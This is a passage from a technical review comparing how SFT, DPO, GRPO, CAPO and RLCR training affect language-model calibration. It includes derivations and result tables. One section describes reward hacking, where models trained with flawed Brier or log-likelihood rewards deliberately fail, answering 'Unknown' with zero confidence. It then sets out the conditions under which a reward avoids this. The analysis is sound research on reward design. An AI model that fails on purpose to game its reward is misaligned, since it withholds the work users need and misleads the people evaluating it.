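The starting model was already overconfident, so the experiment can test which methods reduce overconfidence but not which ones cause it. Starting from a calibrated model would test that. The pre-trained Qwen3 4B was available, and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured its ECE on MMLU at only 0.043. Running GRPO on the calibrated SFT model would also work.

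For DPO, Xie and colleagues paired the right label with a random wrong one on the classification tasks, which resembles an ordinary preference pair. For the written answers to GSM8K and TriviaQA, however, they used an empty string as the rejected response, which is unusual. Such a pair teaches the model to prefer a right answer to an empty one, but not how right answers differ from plausible wrong ones. A chat model would also rarely give an empty reply, which makes the squeezing effect more likely. DPO with realistic wrong answers might have affected confidence differently.

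SFT had the advantage of training directly on what the experiment measured. It applied log loss to the label on the classification tasks and to the verdict "Yes" or "No" for the written answers. Ordinary SFT on example answers includes no such verdicts. In *Confident in a Confidence Score*, average token probability had a prediction-rejection ratio of only 0.024 after full SFT on GSM8K, hardly better than a random ordering of the answers. Xie and colleagues' SFT model had an AUROC of 0.897 on the same task. The models and measures differ, but the contrast suggests that training on verdicts mattered a great deal. It wasn't enough by itself, since GRPO also trained on verdicts and had an AUROC of only 0.799.

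These results come from one small model, and the paper's tables give one figure per method and task, with no range over repeated runs. Differences of a few thousandths in AUROC could easily be noise. The fall in ECE from 0.163 to 0.034 probably isn't, because it is so large and consistent across tasks.

### SFT as a repair after reinforcement learning

Xie and colleagues recommend a short stage of SFT after reinforcement learning to restore calibration. They support this with an SFT run that started from the released Qwen model, so they haven't shown that SFT would restore the calibration of their own GRPO model, although the argument from log loss gives no reason to expect it to fail.

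Accuracy depended heavily on the source of the training answers. When Xie and colleagues fine-tuned the model on GSM8K's original solutions, its test accuracy fell from 92.5% to 83.1%. Those solutions use a different style of reasoning from Qwen's, and imitating them disrupted what the model could already do. Xie and colleagues therefore used *self-distillation*, sampling solutions from the model itself and training on the first one that reached the right result. This raised accuracy to 94.6%. For TriviaQA, they sampled until a response contained one of the accepted answers. Keeping only one right answer per question also helps calibration, as it did in the two-illness example.

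Self-distillation makes the comparison of SFT with GRPO fairer as well, because both methods then train on text in the model's own style. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) also trains Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with SFT and GRPO on the same problems, but its SFT solutions come from another model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. A difference in confidence between the two trained models could therefore reflect both the source of the solutions and the training objective.

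The repair slightly reduced factual recall. SFT lowered accuracy on TriviaQA from 54.2% to 52.5% without documents and from 72.7% to 72.3% with them, while GRPO raised both slightly. On the other five tasks, SFT gave the highest accuracy of the three methods.

All seven test tasks also appeared in the training data, so these results can't show how well the repair carries over to new kinds of question. Yaldiz and colleagues found that SFT also lowered ECE on data from outside the training distribution. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a more mixed result for stated confidence. An SFT stage meant to correct overconfidence lowered ECE from 0.344 to 0.142 on familiar data and from 0.469 to 0.255 on unfamiliar data. The model's stated confidence fell overall, but on the unfamiliar data it also separated right answers from wrong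 ones slightly less well, with AUROC falling from 0.657 to 0.612.

An alternative to adding SFT is to change what GRPO rewards, but this can be difficult. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) describes several attempts with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on TriviaQA, using a reward for correctness plus a Brier term for stated confidence. In the longest run, of 437 steps, average stated confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93, so ECE depended mostly on accuracy. It was 0.121 when 81% of answers were right and 0.222 when 69% were. SFT from the same checkpoint reached an ECE of 0.031. These results show that a better reward doesn't automatically produce calibration, but the GRPO runs were only lightly tuned, and a more careful run might succeed.

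### Using confidence to decide when to retrieve

Xie and colleagues also tested whether calibration is useful in a system that can retrieve documents. The model first answers a TriviaQA question from memory. If its self-evaluation confidence is below a chosen threshold, the system retrieves documents, the model answers again, and the system keeps the answer with the higher confidence. The aim is to retrieve only when it helps, because retrieval takes time and computing power.

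They compared the starting model with the SFT model. The last column below is each model's accuracy without retrieval (54.2% for the starting model and 52.5% for the SFT model) plus its gain.

| Model | Threshold | Questions with retrieval | Gain in accuracy | Resulting accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.01 | 21.5% | 7.9 points | 62.1% |
| Starting model | 0.10 | 25.0% | 9.1 points | 63.3% |
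| Starting model | 0.90 | 30.6% | 10.6 points | 64.8% |
| Starting model | always retrieve | 100% | 17.8 points | 72.0% |
| After SFT | 0.20 | 19.4% | 8.3 points | 60.8% |
| After SFT | 0.70 | 57.6% | 18.8 points | 71.3% |
| After SFT | 0.90 | 83.5% | 19.7 points | 72.2% |
| After SFT | always retrieve | 100% | 19.8 points | 72.3% |

The clearest benefit of calibration is control over how often the system retrieves documents. Raising the confidence threshold from 0.01 to 0.90 barely changed the starting model's retrieval rate, because most of its confidences were close to 0 or 1. With the SFT model, a developer could set almost any retrieval rate by adjusting the threshold. At a threshold of 0.70, the system retrieved documents for 58% of questions and got 95% of the gain from always retrieving.

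Xie and colleagues also claim that the SFT model uses retrieval more efficiently, but the evidence for this is weak. At a threshold of 0.20, the SFT model gained 0.43 points of accuracy for each percent of questions with retrieval, compared with 0.36 for the starting model at a threshold of 0.10. However, the SFT model began with lower accuracy, so it had more to gain. When both models used retrieval on about 20% of questions, the starting model's final accuracy was 62.1% and the SFT model's was 60.8%, though the starting model's retrieval rate was about two percentage points higher.

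Some of the control might be available without retraining. In the starting model, the six most confident groups of TriviaQA answers all had an average confidence of 1.000 to three decimal places, yet their accuracy ranged from 45% to 94%. The order of the confidences was still informative, but the differences were too small to show after rounding. A threshold much closer to 1 than 0.90 could have sent more of the doubtful answers to retrieval, and a temperature fitted on a few hundred labelled questions could have spread the confidences out.

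## GRPO when the model reasons before it answers

When a model writes its reasoning first, the probability of its answer depends on what it has just written. Yaldiz and colleagues measured that probability after SFT and after GRPO in Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Like Xie and colleagues, they found that SFT gave much better calibration than GRPO. They also found that much of the models' high confidence after GRPO came from the reasoning they wrote before answering.

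### Multiple-choice questions and content moderation

Each model was trained separately on two tasks, with 500 examples per task. The tasks were CommonsenseQA and OpenAI Moderation, a set of prompts to label "Safe" or "Unsafe". Two other datasets were used only for testing: OpenBookQA, and XSTest, which checks whether models treat harmless requests as dangerous. SFT used only the correct label as its target. GRPO used a right-or-wrong reward and 32 samples per question, and the model could write up to 256 tokens. Confidence was the probability of the final letter or label. The table gives accuracy and then ECE for the 8B model.

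| Test set | Start | After SFT | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 80.5%, 0.168 | 81.3%, 0.060 | 83.8%, 0.148 |
| OpenBookQA (unseen) | 91.6%, 0.072 | 91.8%, 0.043 | 94.4%, 0.049 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 81.8%, 0.173 | 88.1%, 0.039 | 88.8%, 0.107 |
| XSTest (unseen) | 83.6%, 0.155 | 86.8%, 0.068 | 86.2%, 0.135 |

Across all 12 combinations of model and test set, average ECE was 0.182 at the start, 0.063 after SFT and 0.133 after GRPO. Average accuracy was 80.1%, 83.2% and 86.0%, respectively. These accuracies are probably slightly too high, because Yaldiz and colleagues picked the checkpoint that did best on the test set.

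They attribute most of GRPO's lower ECE to its higher accuracy, and the figures support this. If all the calibration error came from overconfidence, average confidence rose only from 98.3% before GRPO to 99.3% after. On both moderation sets, the 1.7B model's ECE after GRPO equalled its error rate, so it was completely certain of every answer. But confidence had almost no room to rise, so this experiment, like Xie and colleagues', can't show that GRPO causes overconfidence. GRPO doesn't always lower ECE. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that GRPO had the highest overall accuracy of the methods tested but worse overall calibration than the starting model.

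### Why the final token is almost always certain

Yaldiz and colleagues sampled 64 responses to each training question from the starting models and recorded the probability of the final letter or label. Depending on the model and task, this probability was above 0.99 in 95% to nearly 100% of responses, whether the answer was right or wrong.

They then took responses in which the model had chosen one option with near certainty, and replaced the reasoning with text the model had written for a different question, where it had reached a different option. For example, a model that had chosen B for a question about where to keep milk would see that question followed by its own reasoning about musical instruments, which ends in D. The model switched to the option in the transplanted reasoning in 92% to 100% of cases, and it was still almost certain. The final token therefore repeats the conclusion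 of the reasoning, and its probability measures how clearly the reasoning points to an option. If the token reflected a check of the answer against the question, the mismatch should have lowered its probability.

As a forecast of text, that probability is reasonable. After "so the answer must be C", nearly every writer puts C, and log loss favours a probability near 1 there even if C is wrong. The model's uncertainty shows up earlier, in which line of reasoning it happens to write. Suppose its reasoning leads to A in 70% of samples and to B in 30%, and the final token follows the reasoning with probability 0.99. Over many samples, A appears with probability

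$$0.7 \times 0.99 + 0.3 \times 0.01 = 0.696.$$

The sampled-answer confidence is therefore about 0.70, but the answer probability is 0.99 in almost every response. If A is right 70% of the time, the sampled-answer confidence is calibrated and the answer probability is far too high.

Other researchers have observed the same effect. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a pre-registered plan to compute ECE from token probabilities. The problem with the plan was that a model that names an answer while reasoning then gives it an inflated probability. In *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026), a model that handles images and text had to reason and answer several times in one conversation. The probability of its answer was clearly below 1 the first time and close to 1 every time after that. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) avoids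 the problem by interrupting the model after 95% of its reasoning and asking for its current answer.

A right-or-wrong reward checks only the answer letter, so a right answer gets the same reward whether its probability was 0.7 or 0.99. GRPO therefore wouldn't favour calibrated responses even if they were common. Yaldiz and colleagues conclude that GRPO can't improve calibration because the starting model produces no calibrated responses for it to reinforce, but that can't be the whole reason. In an appendix, they themselves expect GRPO to push a calibrated probability of 0.7 upwards, which agrees with the two-illness example if the reasoning is treated as part of the notes.

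### What if the SFT models had reasoned too?

The SFT models answered immediately, while the GRPO models reasoned first. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the difference in calibration comes from the training objective and how much comes from the reasoning. Separating the two effects would take two more runs, SFT with reasoning and GRPO without it.

The swap experiment suggests that SFT would lose much of its advantage if the model reasoned before answering. Developers usually train on solutions that reach the right answer, where the final letter always matches the reasoning. Training on these with log loss teaches the model to assign a probability near 1 to whichever letter its reasoning reaches, even when the reasoning is wrong.

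*From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (Ma, Schell and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for this. It measured the average probability of the answer tokens after written reasoning. One of the models tested, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, had learned through SFT to imitate a larger model's reasoning. On GSMHard, a version of GSM8K with larger numbers, it was right 32% of the time and had an ECE of 0.637, which implies an average confidence of about 96%. So a model can be extremely overconfident after reasoning when it learned to reason through SFT. The model and task are different from those in the missing run, so this result doesn't replace it.

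According to the two-illness calculation, GRPO without reasoning should also lead to overconfidence, because always giving the likelier answer earns the most reward on average. When the model reasons first, the final token is already certain before GRPO training starts.

### A separate loss for the answer token

Yaldiz and colleagues' remedy is to set the answer token's advantage to zero and train that token with a cross-entropy loss instead. All other tokens keep their GRPO advantage. The cross-entropy target gives the sampled answer a probability of 1 if it is right, and spreads the probability equally over all the options if it is wrong.

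With two options, this loss has a calibrated optimum. Consider reasoning after which "Safe" is the right label with probability $t$, and let $q$ be the model's probability for "Safe". The model samples its label, so there are four cases:

| Sampled label | Right label | How often | Target for "Safe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | $qt$ | 1 |
| Safe | Unsafe | $q(1-t)$ | 1/2 |
| Unsafe | Safe | $(1-q)t$ | 1/2 |
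| Unsafe | Unsafe | $(1-q)(1-t)$ | 0 |

The average target is $(q+t)/2$, halfway between the model's probability $q$ and the true probability $t$. Each step therefore moves $q$ towards $t$ at half the speed of SFT on the true labels. With more options, the loss can make the model underconfident. If one of five letters is right 80% of the time and the others 5% each, the model's probability for the most likely letter settles at 0.54.

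The trained models stayed well short of this optimum, perhaps because the extra loss had a weight of only 0.001. Their ECE averaged 0.085. It was lower than ordinary GRPO's in all 12 combinations but lower than SFT's in only three. Average accuracy was 86.3%, so if the remaining calibration error was all overconfidence, average confidence was still about 95%. Accuracy was slightly higher on average than with ordinary GRPO, although it fell from 81.8% to 79.2% for the 4B model on CommonsenseQA.

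Correcting confidences after training worked about as well as the modified loss on the moderation tasks. Isotonic regression uses labelled examples to replace each confidence with the accuracy observed around that level, never mapping a higher confidence to a lower value. Ordinary GRPO followed by isotonic regression had a lower ECE than the modified loss alone in five of six comparisons, and combining the modified loss with isotonic regression usually worked best. Isotonic regression can't reorder answers, so it can't help much if a model's confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. The modified loss could in principle improve that separation, but Yaldiz and colleagues don't report AUROC, which would measure it.

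### Ranking whole responses

If the uncertainty lies in the reasoning, the probabilities of all the tokens may be more informative than the probability of the last token. Ma and colleagues found that averages over the whole response had a lower ECE than averages over the answer tokens in all 15 combinations of model and question set.

Some of this apparent calibration was luck. For Qwen3-8B in its reasoning mode, the average token probability had an ECE of 0.006 on GSM8K, where accuracy was 95.8%, and 0.144 on GSMHard, where accuracy was 81.0%. Average confidence was therefore about 95% on both sets, even though GSMHard is harder, and it looked calibrated on GSM8K only because accuracy there happened to be similar. Average token probability doesn't estimate the chance that a response is right, so it makes more sense to test how well it ranks responses.

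Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs*, did this for Qwen2.5-Math models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, trained with GRPO on 20,000 mathematics problems. Their confidence score is the geometric mean of the token probabilities over the whole response. They computed AUROC separately for each question, comparing right and wrong responses to that question, and averaged the results. Being less confident on harder questions therefore does not raise a model's score.

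As GRPO training went on, accuracy rose and AUROC steadily fell. On AIME 2025, a competition with 30 problems, AUROC after training was 0.63 for the smaller model and 0.54 for the larger one, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

Wang and colleagues blame the way GRPO computes advantages. Every right response in a group gets the same advantage, and every wrong response gets another, regardless of how confident the model was in each. Let $\ell$ be the average log-probability of a response's tokens. Without group normalisation, which they left out, GRPO's gradient increases the gap $\ell_{\text{right}} - \ell_{\text{wrong}}$ with equal weight on every pair of a right and a wrong response. AUROC instead measures the fraction of pairs in which the gap is positive.

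The average gap and the share of pairs in the right order can move in opposite directions. Suppose three pairs have gaps of 0.2, 0.1 and −0.1. The average gap is 0.07, and two of the three pairs are in the right order. If training changes the gaps to 1.0, −0.1 and −0.2, the average rises to 0.23, but only one pair is still in the right order.

Wang and colleagues prove that maximising the average gap doesn't guarantee the best AUROC. AUROC can therefore decline, but the proof doesn't predict that it will, since training could also widen every gap. They suggest that it declines because GRPO sharpens the model's output, making right and wrong responses both more probable and harder to tell apart. That matches the narrowing gap reported in *Revisiting Entropy*.

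Their alternative, CAPO (calibration-aware policy optimisation), makes the advantage depend on the model's confidence. A right response $i$ gets

$$\tilde{A}_i = \sum_{j \text{ wrong}} \sigma\left(\frac{\ell_j - \ell_i}{\tau}\right),$$

and a wrong response gets the corresponding negative sum over the right ones. The constant $\tau$ was 0.5 for the 7B model. If a right response has $\ell = -0.1$ and a wrong one has $\ell = -0.5$, the pair contributes 0.31. If the values are the other way round, it contributes 0.69. Pairs in the wrong order therefore get more than twice the push.

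CAPO also excludes some responses from training. It drops correct responses with very low probability under the reference model, because they may be lucky guesses, and wrong responses with very high probability (an average token probability above about 0.95), because they may contain only a small slip. Without this filter, entropy rose and accuracy stalled. But the filter probably also removes some of the most confident errors.

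With CAPO, AUROC on AIME 2025 was 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.79 for the larger one, at about the same accuracy as GRPO. Better ranking also improved accuracy when the researchers sampled 16 responses per problem and weighted each response's vote by its confidence. On AIME 2024 and 2025 combined, the 7B model's accuracy was 38.3% with CAPO and 33.3% with GRPO, a difference of three problems out of 60.

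### Confidence before, during and after reasoning

*Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, from July 2026, reports more favourable results for GRPO. It compares SFT, GRPO and on-policy distillation on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

In on-policy distillation, a student model writes a response and learns to match a stronger teacher model's token probabilities on it. The student learns from its own text, as in GRPO, but has a target for every token, as in SFT. The second step of training the small Qwen3 models uses this technique, and *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses it so that the student can learn from the kinds of mistakes it makes itself.

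The student can also become more confident than its own knowledge justifies. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) found in *The Illusion of Certainty* that on-policy distillation raised accuracy but left models' stated confidence far too high. They trace this to teachers that see extra information during training. For example, a teacher that has seen the solution is sure of the answer, and the student copies that certainty without having seen the solution. The teacher in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* was the same larger model that wrote the SFT solutions, and its greater knowledge might have a similar but milder effect.

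Confidence in this comparison is based on the 20 likeliest next tokens at each position:

$$c = -\frac{1}{20} \sum_{k=1}^{20} \log p_k.$$

When one token takes nearly all the probability, the other 19 have tiny probabilities and the score is high. The score isn't a probability, so it can rank responses but has no ECE. The paper tests it in three ways:

- **Before reasoning:** the score for the first token should be higher on problems that the model solves by majority vote than on those it doesn't. The table gives the AUROC.
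- **During reasoning:** generation stops when the average score over a sliding window falls below a threshold. The table gives accuracy on AIME 2024 with the full token budget and with 30% of it.
- **After reasoning:** the average score over the whole response selects the most confident 10% of 256 responses, which then vote. The table compares their accuracy with that of an ordinary majority vote.

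The first and third tests are averages over AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC 2023 and MATH500.

| Model | Before: AUROC | During: full budget, 30% | After: all vote, top 10% vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.594 | not reported | 46.2%, 46.4% |
| SFT | 0.526 | 18.8%, 26.9% | 59.8%, 54.4% |
| GRPO | 0.320 | 21.6%, 22.9% | 57.4%, 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.644 | 20.8%, 26.5% | 58.5%, 53.5% |

GRPO had the lowest AUROC before reasoning, 0.320, because the model tended to be more certain of its first token on problems it went on to fail. The score is still useful, since reversing it would give an AUROC of 0.680, higher than that of on-policy distillation. A developer would need labelled problems to discover that the score should be reversed.

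A model can do well on one test and badly on another because the tests measure different things. *CALIBER* (2026) distinguishes confidence before reasoning, which estimates whether the model is likely to solve the problem, from confidence after reasoning, which estimates whether its answer is right.

SFT benefited most from early stopping on both AIME sets, gaining 8.1 and 8.5 percentage points. But on MATH500, which has far more problems, on-policy distillation gained more than SFT, 6.6 points compared with 4.6.

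Early stopping may also work partly by cutting off long responses, which are wrong more often. Mallappa (2026), in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, studied the same token score in 8,000 responses from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had learned to imitate another model's reasoning. The score's lowest average over any 2,048-token window ranked responses to the same problem with an AUROC of 0.585 on MATH500 and 0.625 on GSM8K. Ranking shorter responses higher gave 0.715 and 0.636. After controlling for length, the score was no better than guessing. Stopping on low confidence was no better than sampling fewer responses with the same compute. The study covers only one small model, but *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* doesn't compare its scores with response length.

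When the models reasoned before answering, selecting confident responses clearly helped only the GRPO model. Its average gain was 5.4 points. The rise from 29.3% to 40.7% on AIME 2025 amounts to only three or four problems, so the rise from 83.2% to 86.7% on MATH500 is firmer evidence. Token scores on AIME 2024 may explain why the methods differ. After GRPO, right and wrong responses had similar scores at first and then separated. After on-policy distillation, wrong responses scored higher than right ones later in the response. After SFT, there was a small gap between right and wrong responses throughout, but their whole-response averages overlapped heavily.

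### Does GRPO improve or damage the ranking of responses?

Yaldiz and colleagues' results are compatible with those of *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, because confidence measured from the final token can differ from confidence measured from the whole response. A model can give its final answer a probability of 0.99 in every response, even if its reasoning shows more signs of uncertainty before wrong answers than before right ones.

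The disagreement with Wang and colleagues is harder to dismiss. Both experiments rank whole responses to the same mathematics problem by token-level confidence, and one finds that GRPO damages the ranking while the other finds it useful. They differ in several ways:

| | Wang and colleagues | *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
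| Confidence from | tokens the model wrote | 20 likeliest tokens at each position |
| Longest response in training | 3,046 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Weight of entropy bonus | 0 | 0.001 |
| Test | AUROC over all pairs | vote among the top 10% |

The starting model may matter most. Before training, selecting confident responses improved Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score by only 0.2 points, so its ranking of responses by confidence had little room to get worse. Wang and colleagues started from a model without instruction tuning, whose ranking was worse after GRPO. The entropy bonus may also have helped, since *Revisiting Entropy* found that rewarding entropy kept the confidence of right and wrong responses further apart.

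The two tests can also give conflicting results for the same model. Suppose ten responses are ranked from most to least confident, and the first is right, the next six are wrong and the last three are right. Only six of the 24 pairs of a right and a wrong response are in the correct order, so the AUROC is 0.25, but the top 10% is entirely correct. Computing both measures on the same responses throughout one GRPO run, with a control for length, would show whether GRPO worsens the ranking as a whole while improving it at the top.

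## Training the stated confidence with SFT, DPO, GRPO and PPO

A right-or-wrong reward doesn't depend on a model's stated confidence, so it can't teach the model to state its confidence accurately. If that reward causes models' overconfidence, GRPO should calibrate their stated confidence once the reward depends on it. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond Binary Rewards* with RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards).

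### A reward for correctness and calibration

In RLCR, the model reasons, answers, writes a short analysis of what might be wrong, and then states a confidence $s$ between 0 and 1. With $y = 1$ for a right answer and $y = 0$ for a wrong one, the reward is

$$r = y - (s - y)^2.$$

The first term is the usual right-or-wrong reward, and the second is the Brier score with its sign reversed. If an answer is right with probability $p$, the average reward is

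$$p - p(1-s)^2 - (1-p)s^2.$$

This is highest at $s = p$, where it equals $p^2$. Since $p^2$ grows with $p$, the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating the true probability that it is right. The table applies the formula to the two-illness example, where A is right 70% of the time.

| Output | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
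| "A, 70%" | 0.91 | −0.49 | 0.49 |
| "A, 99%" | 1.00 | −0.98 | 0.41 |
| "A, 50%" | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.45 |
| "B, 30%" | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.09 |
| "B, 0%" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

PPO-C's reward is linear in the stated confidence, so it favours the ends of the scale, whereas RLCR's reward is highest when the stated confidence equals the true probability of being correct. But RLCR still maximises a reward, so if A has a 70% chance of being correct, the best policy without a KL penalty is to write "A, 70%" every time. The stated confidence is then calibrated, but the answer probability for A is 1.

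### RLCR compared with a right-or-wrong reward

Damani and colleagues trained the pre-trained model Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO. They sampled 32 responses per prompt, used no KL penalty and switched off group normalisation, following Turtel and colleagues. One run used 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from two paragraphs. To create real uncertainty, they removed one of the two needed paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third. A second run used 15,000 mathematics problems. They also repeated the HotpotQA experiment with Qwen3-8B and with OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, which is from a different model family.

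Each cell in the table gives accuracy and then the ECE of the stated confidence.

| Model and test | Before training | Right-or-wrong reward | RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 39.7%, 0.53 | 63.0%, 0.37 | 62.1%, 0.03 |
| the same model, six other test sets | 53.3%, 0.40 | 53.9%, 0.46 | 56.2%, 0.21 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 56.1%, 0.39 | 72.9%, 0.26 | 72.7%, 0.10 |
| the same model, five other test sets | 47.8%, 0.45 | 52.5%, 0.49 | 50.9%, 0.25 |
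| OLMo-2-7B, HotpotQA | 16.4%, 0.79 | 61.7%, 0.38 | 61.3%, 0.09 |
| the same model, six other test sets | 47.8%, 0.48 | 50.8%, 0.48 | 49.3%, 0.20 |
| Qwen3-8B, HotpotQA | 61.1%, 0.34 | 62.7%, 0.36 | 61.8%, 0.23 |
| the same model, six other test sets | 62.8%, 0.28 | 65.5%, 0.29 | 65.6%, 0.17 |

RLCR gave a lower ECE than the right-or-wrong reward in every row. With the right-or-wrong reward, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy and ECE on HotpotQA add up to 100%, so the model must have claimed near-certainty on almost every question. Its AUROC was 0.50, compared with 0.69 after RLCR. For OLMo-2, RLCR raised AUROC only from 0.51 to 0.58, so most of the drop in ECE came from reducing the model's confidence overall.

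The two versions differ in more than the reward. During training, only the RLCR model wrote an analysis of its uncertainty and stated a confidence. Damani and colleagues therefore gave the right-or-wrong model the analysis prompt at test time, which lowered its HotpotQA ECE from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 even without its analysis, so most of the improvement came from training on the new reward rather than from the prompt.

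A separate 7-billion-parameter classifier was trained with log loss to predict whether the right-or-wrong model's answers were correct. It did nearly as well as RLCR on familiar questions, with an ECE of 0.07 on HotpotQA. In mathematics, it matched RLCR's ECE of 0.10 and ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67. But it ranked answers less well than RLCR on unfamiliar test sets, and it needs a second large model at test time.

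RLCR's confidence is far from reliable on unfamiliar questions, where its ECE was about 0.2. The averages also hide differences between test sets. On CommonsenseQA, all the methods were right about 90% of the time, so the right-or-wrong model's usual high confidence happened to match its accuracy. When the researchers sampled several answers to one question and added up the confidence given to each different answer, RLCR's totals were close to 1 on HotpotQA but above 1 on unfamiliar data, so it was too confident in answers that contradicted each other.

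Rewarding the model for admitting ignorance worked less well. A model trained with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer had an ECE of 0.31 on HotpotQA when prompted to state its confidence with each answer. This reward teaches the model only whether its chance of being right is above or below 50%, not whether it is 55% or 95%.

### Rewards that pay a model to fail on purpose

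Some rewards that combine correctness with a proper scoring rule can be maximized by bad answers. If the Brier term is the whole reward, a model can get a perfect score by giving a useless answer with a confidence of 0. When Damani and colleagues used this reward to further train a model already trained with a right-or-wrong reward, its accuracy fell to 0% and its ECE to 0.00.

Log-likelihood can cause the same problem even when the model also earns 1 for a right answer. Stating the true probability $p$ then earns

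$$p + p \ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

on average. At $p = 0.3$ this is −0.31, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 earns 0. Failing on purpose pays better whenever the model's best answer has less than a 65% chance of being right. The log penalty has no upper limit, so a fixed reward for correctness can't always outweigh it.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, worked out which rewards avoid this. Let $f(s)$ be the reward for a right answer with confidence $s$ and $g(s)$ the reward for a wrong one. For smooth rewards, the model never gains by failing on purpose, and never loses by stating its true probability, if and only if

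$$\frac{f'(s)}{s-1} = \frac{g'(s)}{s} \le 0$$

for every $s$ between 0 and 1, and a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one when confidence is close to 0. The equality makes honest confidence optimal, and the sign ensures that higher confidence never lowers the reward for a right answer or raises it for a wrong one. RLCR's reward meets these conditions. It would no longer do so if the Brier term had twice the weight, because failing would then pay whenever the chance of success was below 50%.

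Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct was trained with Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, with group normalisation switched off. The table shows accuracy by difficulty on a version of HotpotQA with some paragraphs removed, and accuracy on the easiest questions in DeepMath, a mathematics dataset.

| Reward | HotpotQA: easy | medium | hard | DeepMath: easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 53.1% |
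| Plus Brier term (RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 51.1% |
| Plus double Brier term | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| Plus log-likelihood | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Plus log-likelihood, weight 0.19 | 62.7% | 42.0% | 20.9% | 53.3% |

The double Brier term cut accuracy by about a sixth on the easy HotpotQA questions and by more than half on the hard ones, as expected if the model gives up mainly on questions it is unlikely to get right. Late in training, some models answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Reducing the weight of the log term to 0.19 removed the incentive to give up on any question with more than a 1 in 203 chance of success, and accuracy recovered.

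The effect also depended on the data. On BigMath, another mathematics dataset, the double Brier term hardly changed accuracy. Damani and colleagues found that a log-likelihood version of RLCR reached 59.5% on HotpotQA, only 2.6 points below the Brier version, and concluded that the model wasn't exploiting it. But their test questions all included both needed paragraphs, which is where a model gains least by giving up. They also tested a simpler task, in which a model had to guess the next draw from a five-way lottery after seeing at most five earlier draws. With the log-likelihood version, the model nearly always gave an invalid answer with a confidence of 0, whereas the Brier version was right 34.4% of the time and had an ECE of 0.02.

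Rewards that are all highest on average when a model states its true probability of being right can still lead to different errors, because they penalise overconfidence and underconfidence differently. Tan and colleagues include one that gives $s$ for a right answer and $s + \ln(1-s)$ for a wrong one, where $s$ is the stated confidence. If the true probability is 0.7, stating 0.9 instead lowers the average reward by 0.130, while stating 0.5 lowers it by 0.047. Under RLCR's reward, both mistakes lower it by 0.04. Across three small models and four datasets, rewards that penalised overconfidence more heavily generally led to less overconfident models, and the right-or-wrong reward left models the most overconfident. Unlike in the RLCR experiment, the right-or-wrong model also had to state a confidence during training, which makes this a cleaner comparison of rewards under one algorithm.

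### Is there a conflict between accuracy and calibration?

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) claims a "fundamental gradient conflict" between maximising accuracy and minimising calibration error. Its method, DCPO, trains the model to give an answer and an explicit confidence estimate, with a separate training signal for each. The paper reports that in tests on mathematics and code, DCPO matched GRPO's accuracy and had the best calibration of the methods compared.

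Rewarding correct answers conflicts with calibrating the answer probability. In the two-illness example, the correctness reward is highest when the model answers A with probability 1, but the calibrated probability is 0.7. Stated confidence avoids this conflict because the model can always answer A and still write "70%".

The two terms of RLCR's reward can still pull in opposite directions during training. Suppose the model's stated confidence always equals its chance of being right. The correctness term then contributes $p$ to the average reward, and the Brier term contributes $-p(1-p)$. Their slopes show how much each term gains from a better answer:

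| Chance of being right | Slope of correctness term | Slope of Brier term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | −0.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.3 | 1 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 1 | +0.8 | 1.8 |

When the chance of success is below 50%, RLCR's Brier term discourages better answers, because a certain failure is easier to predict than an uncertain success. The correctness term always outweighs this effect, so RLCR still gives the highest expected reward to the answer most likely to be correct. But on a question with a 10% chance of success, the incentive to improve is only a fifth of what the correctness term alone would give.

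The experiments fit this account. In all four comparisons, RLCR was 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points less accurate on its training task than the right-or-wrong reward, and gaps this small could be chance. Accuracy dropped more with the reward that punishes overconfidence more heavily, even though that reward gives no incentive to fail and its total slope at a 10% chance of success is about 0.1. On the easy DeepMath questions, its accuracy was 33.1%, against 53.1% with the right-or-wrong reward. On the other three datasets, it lost at most 2.5 points.

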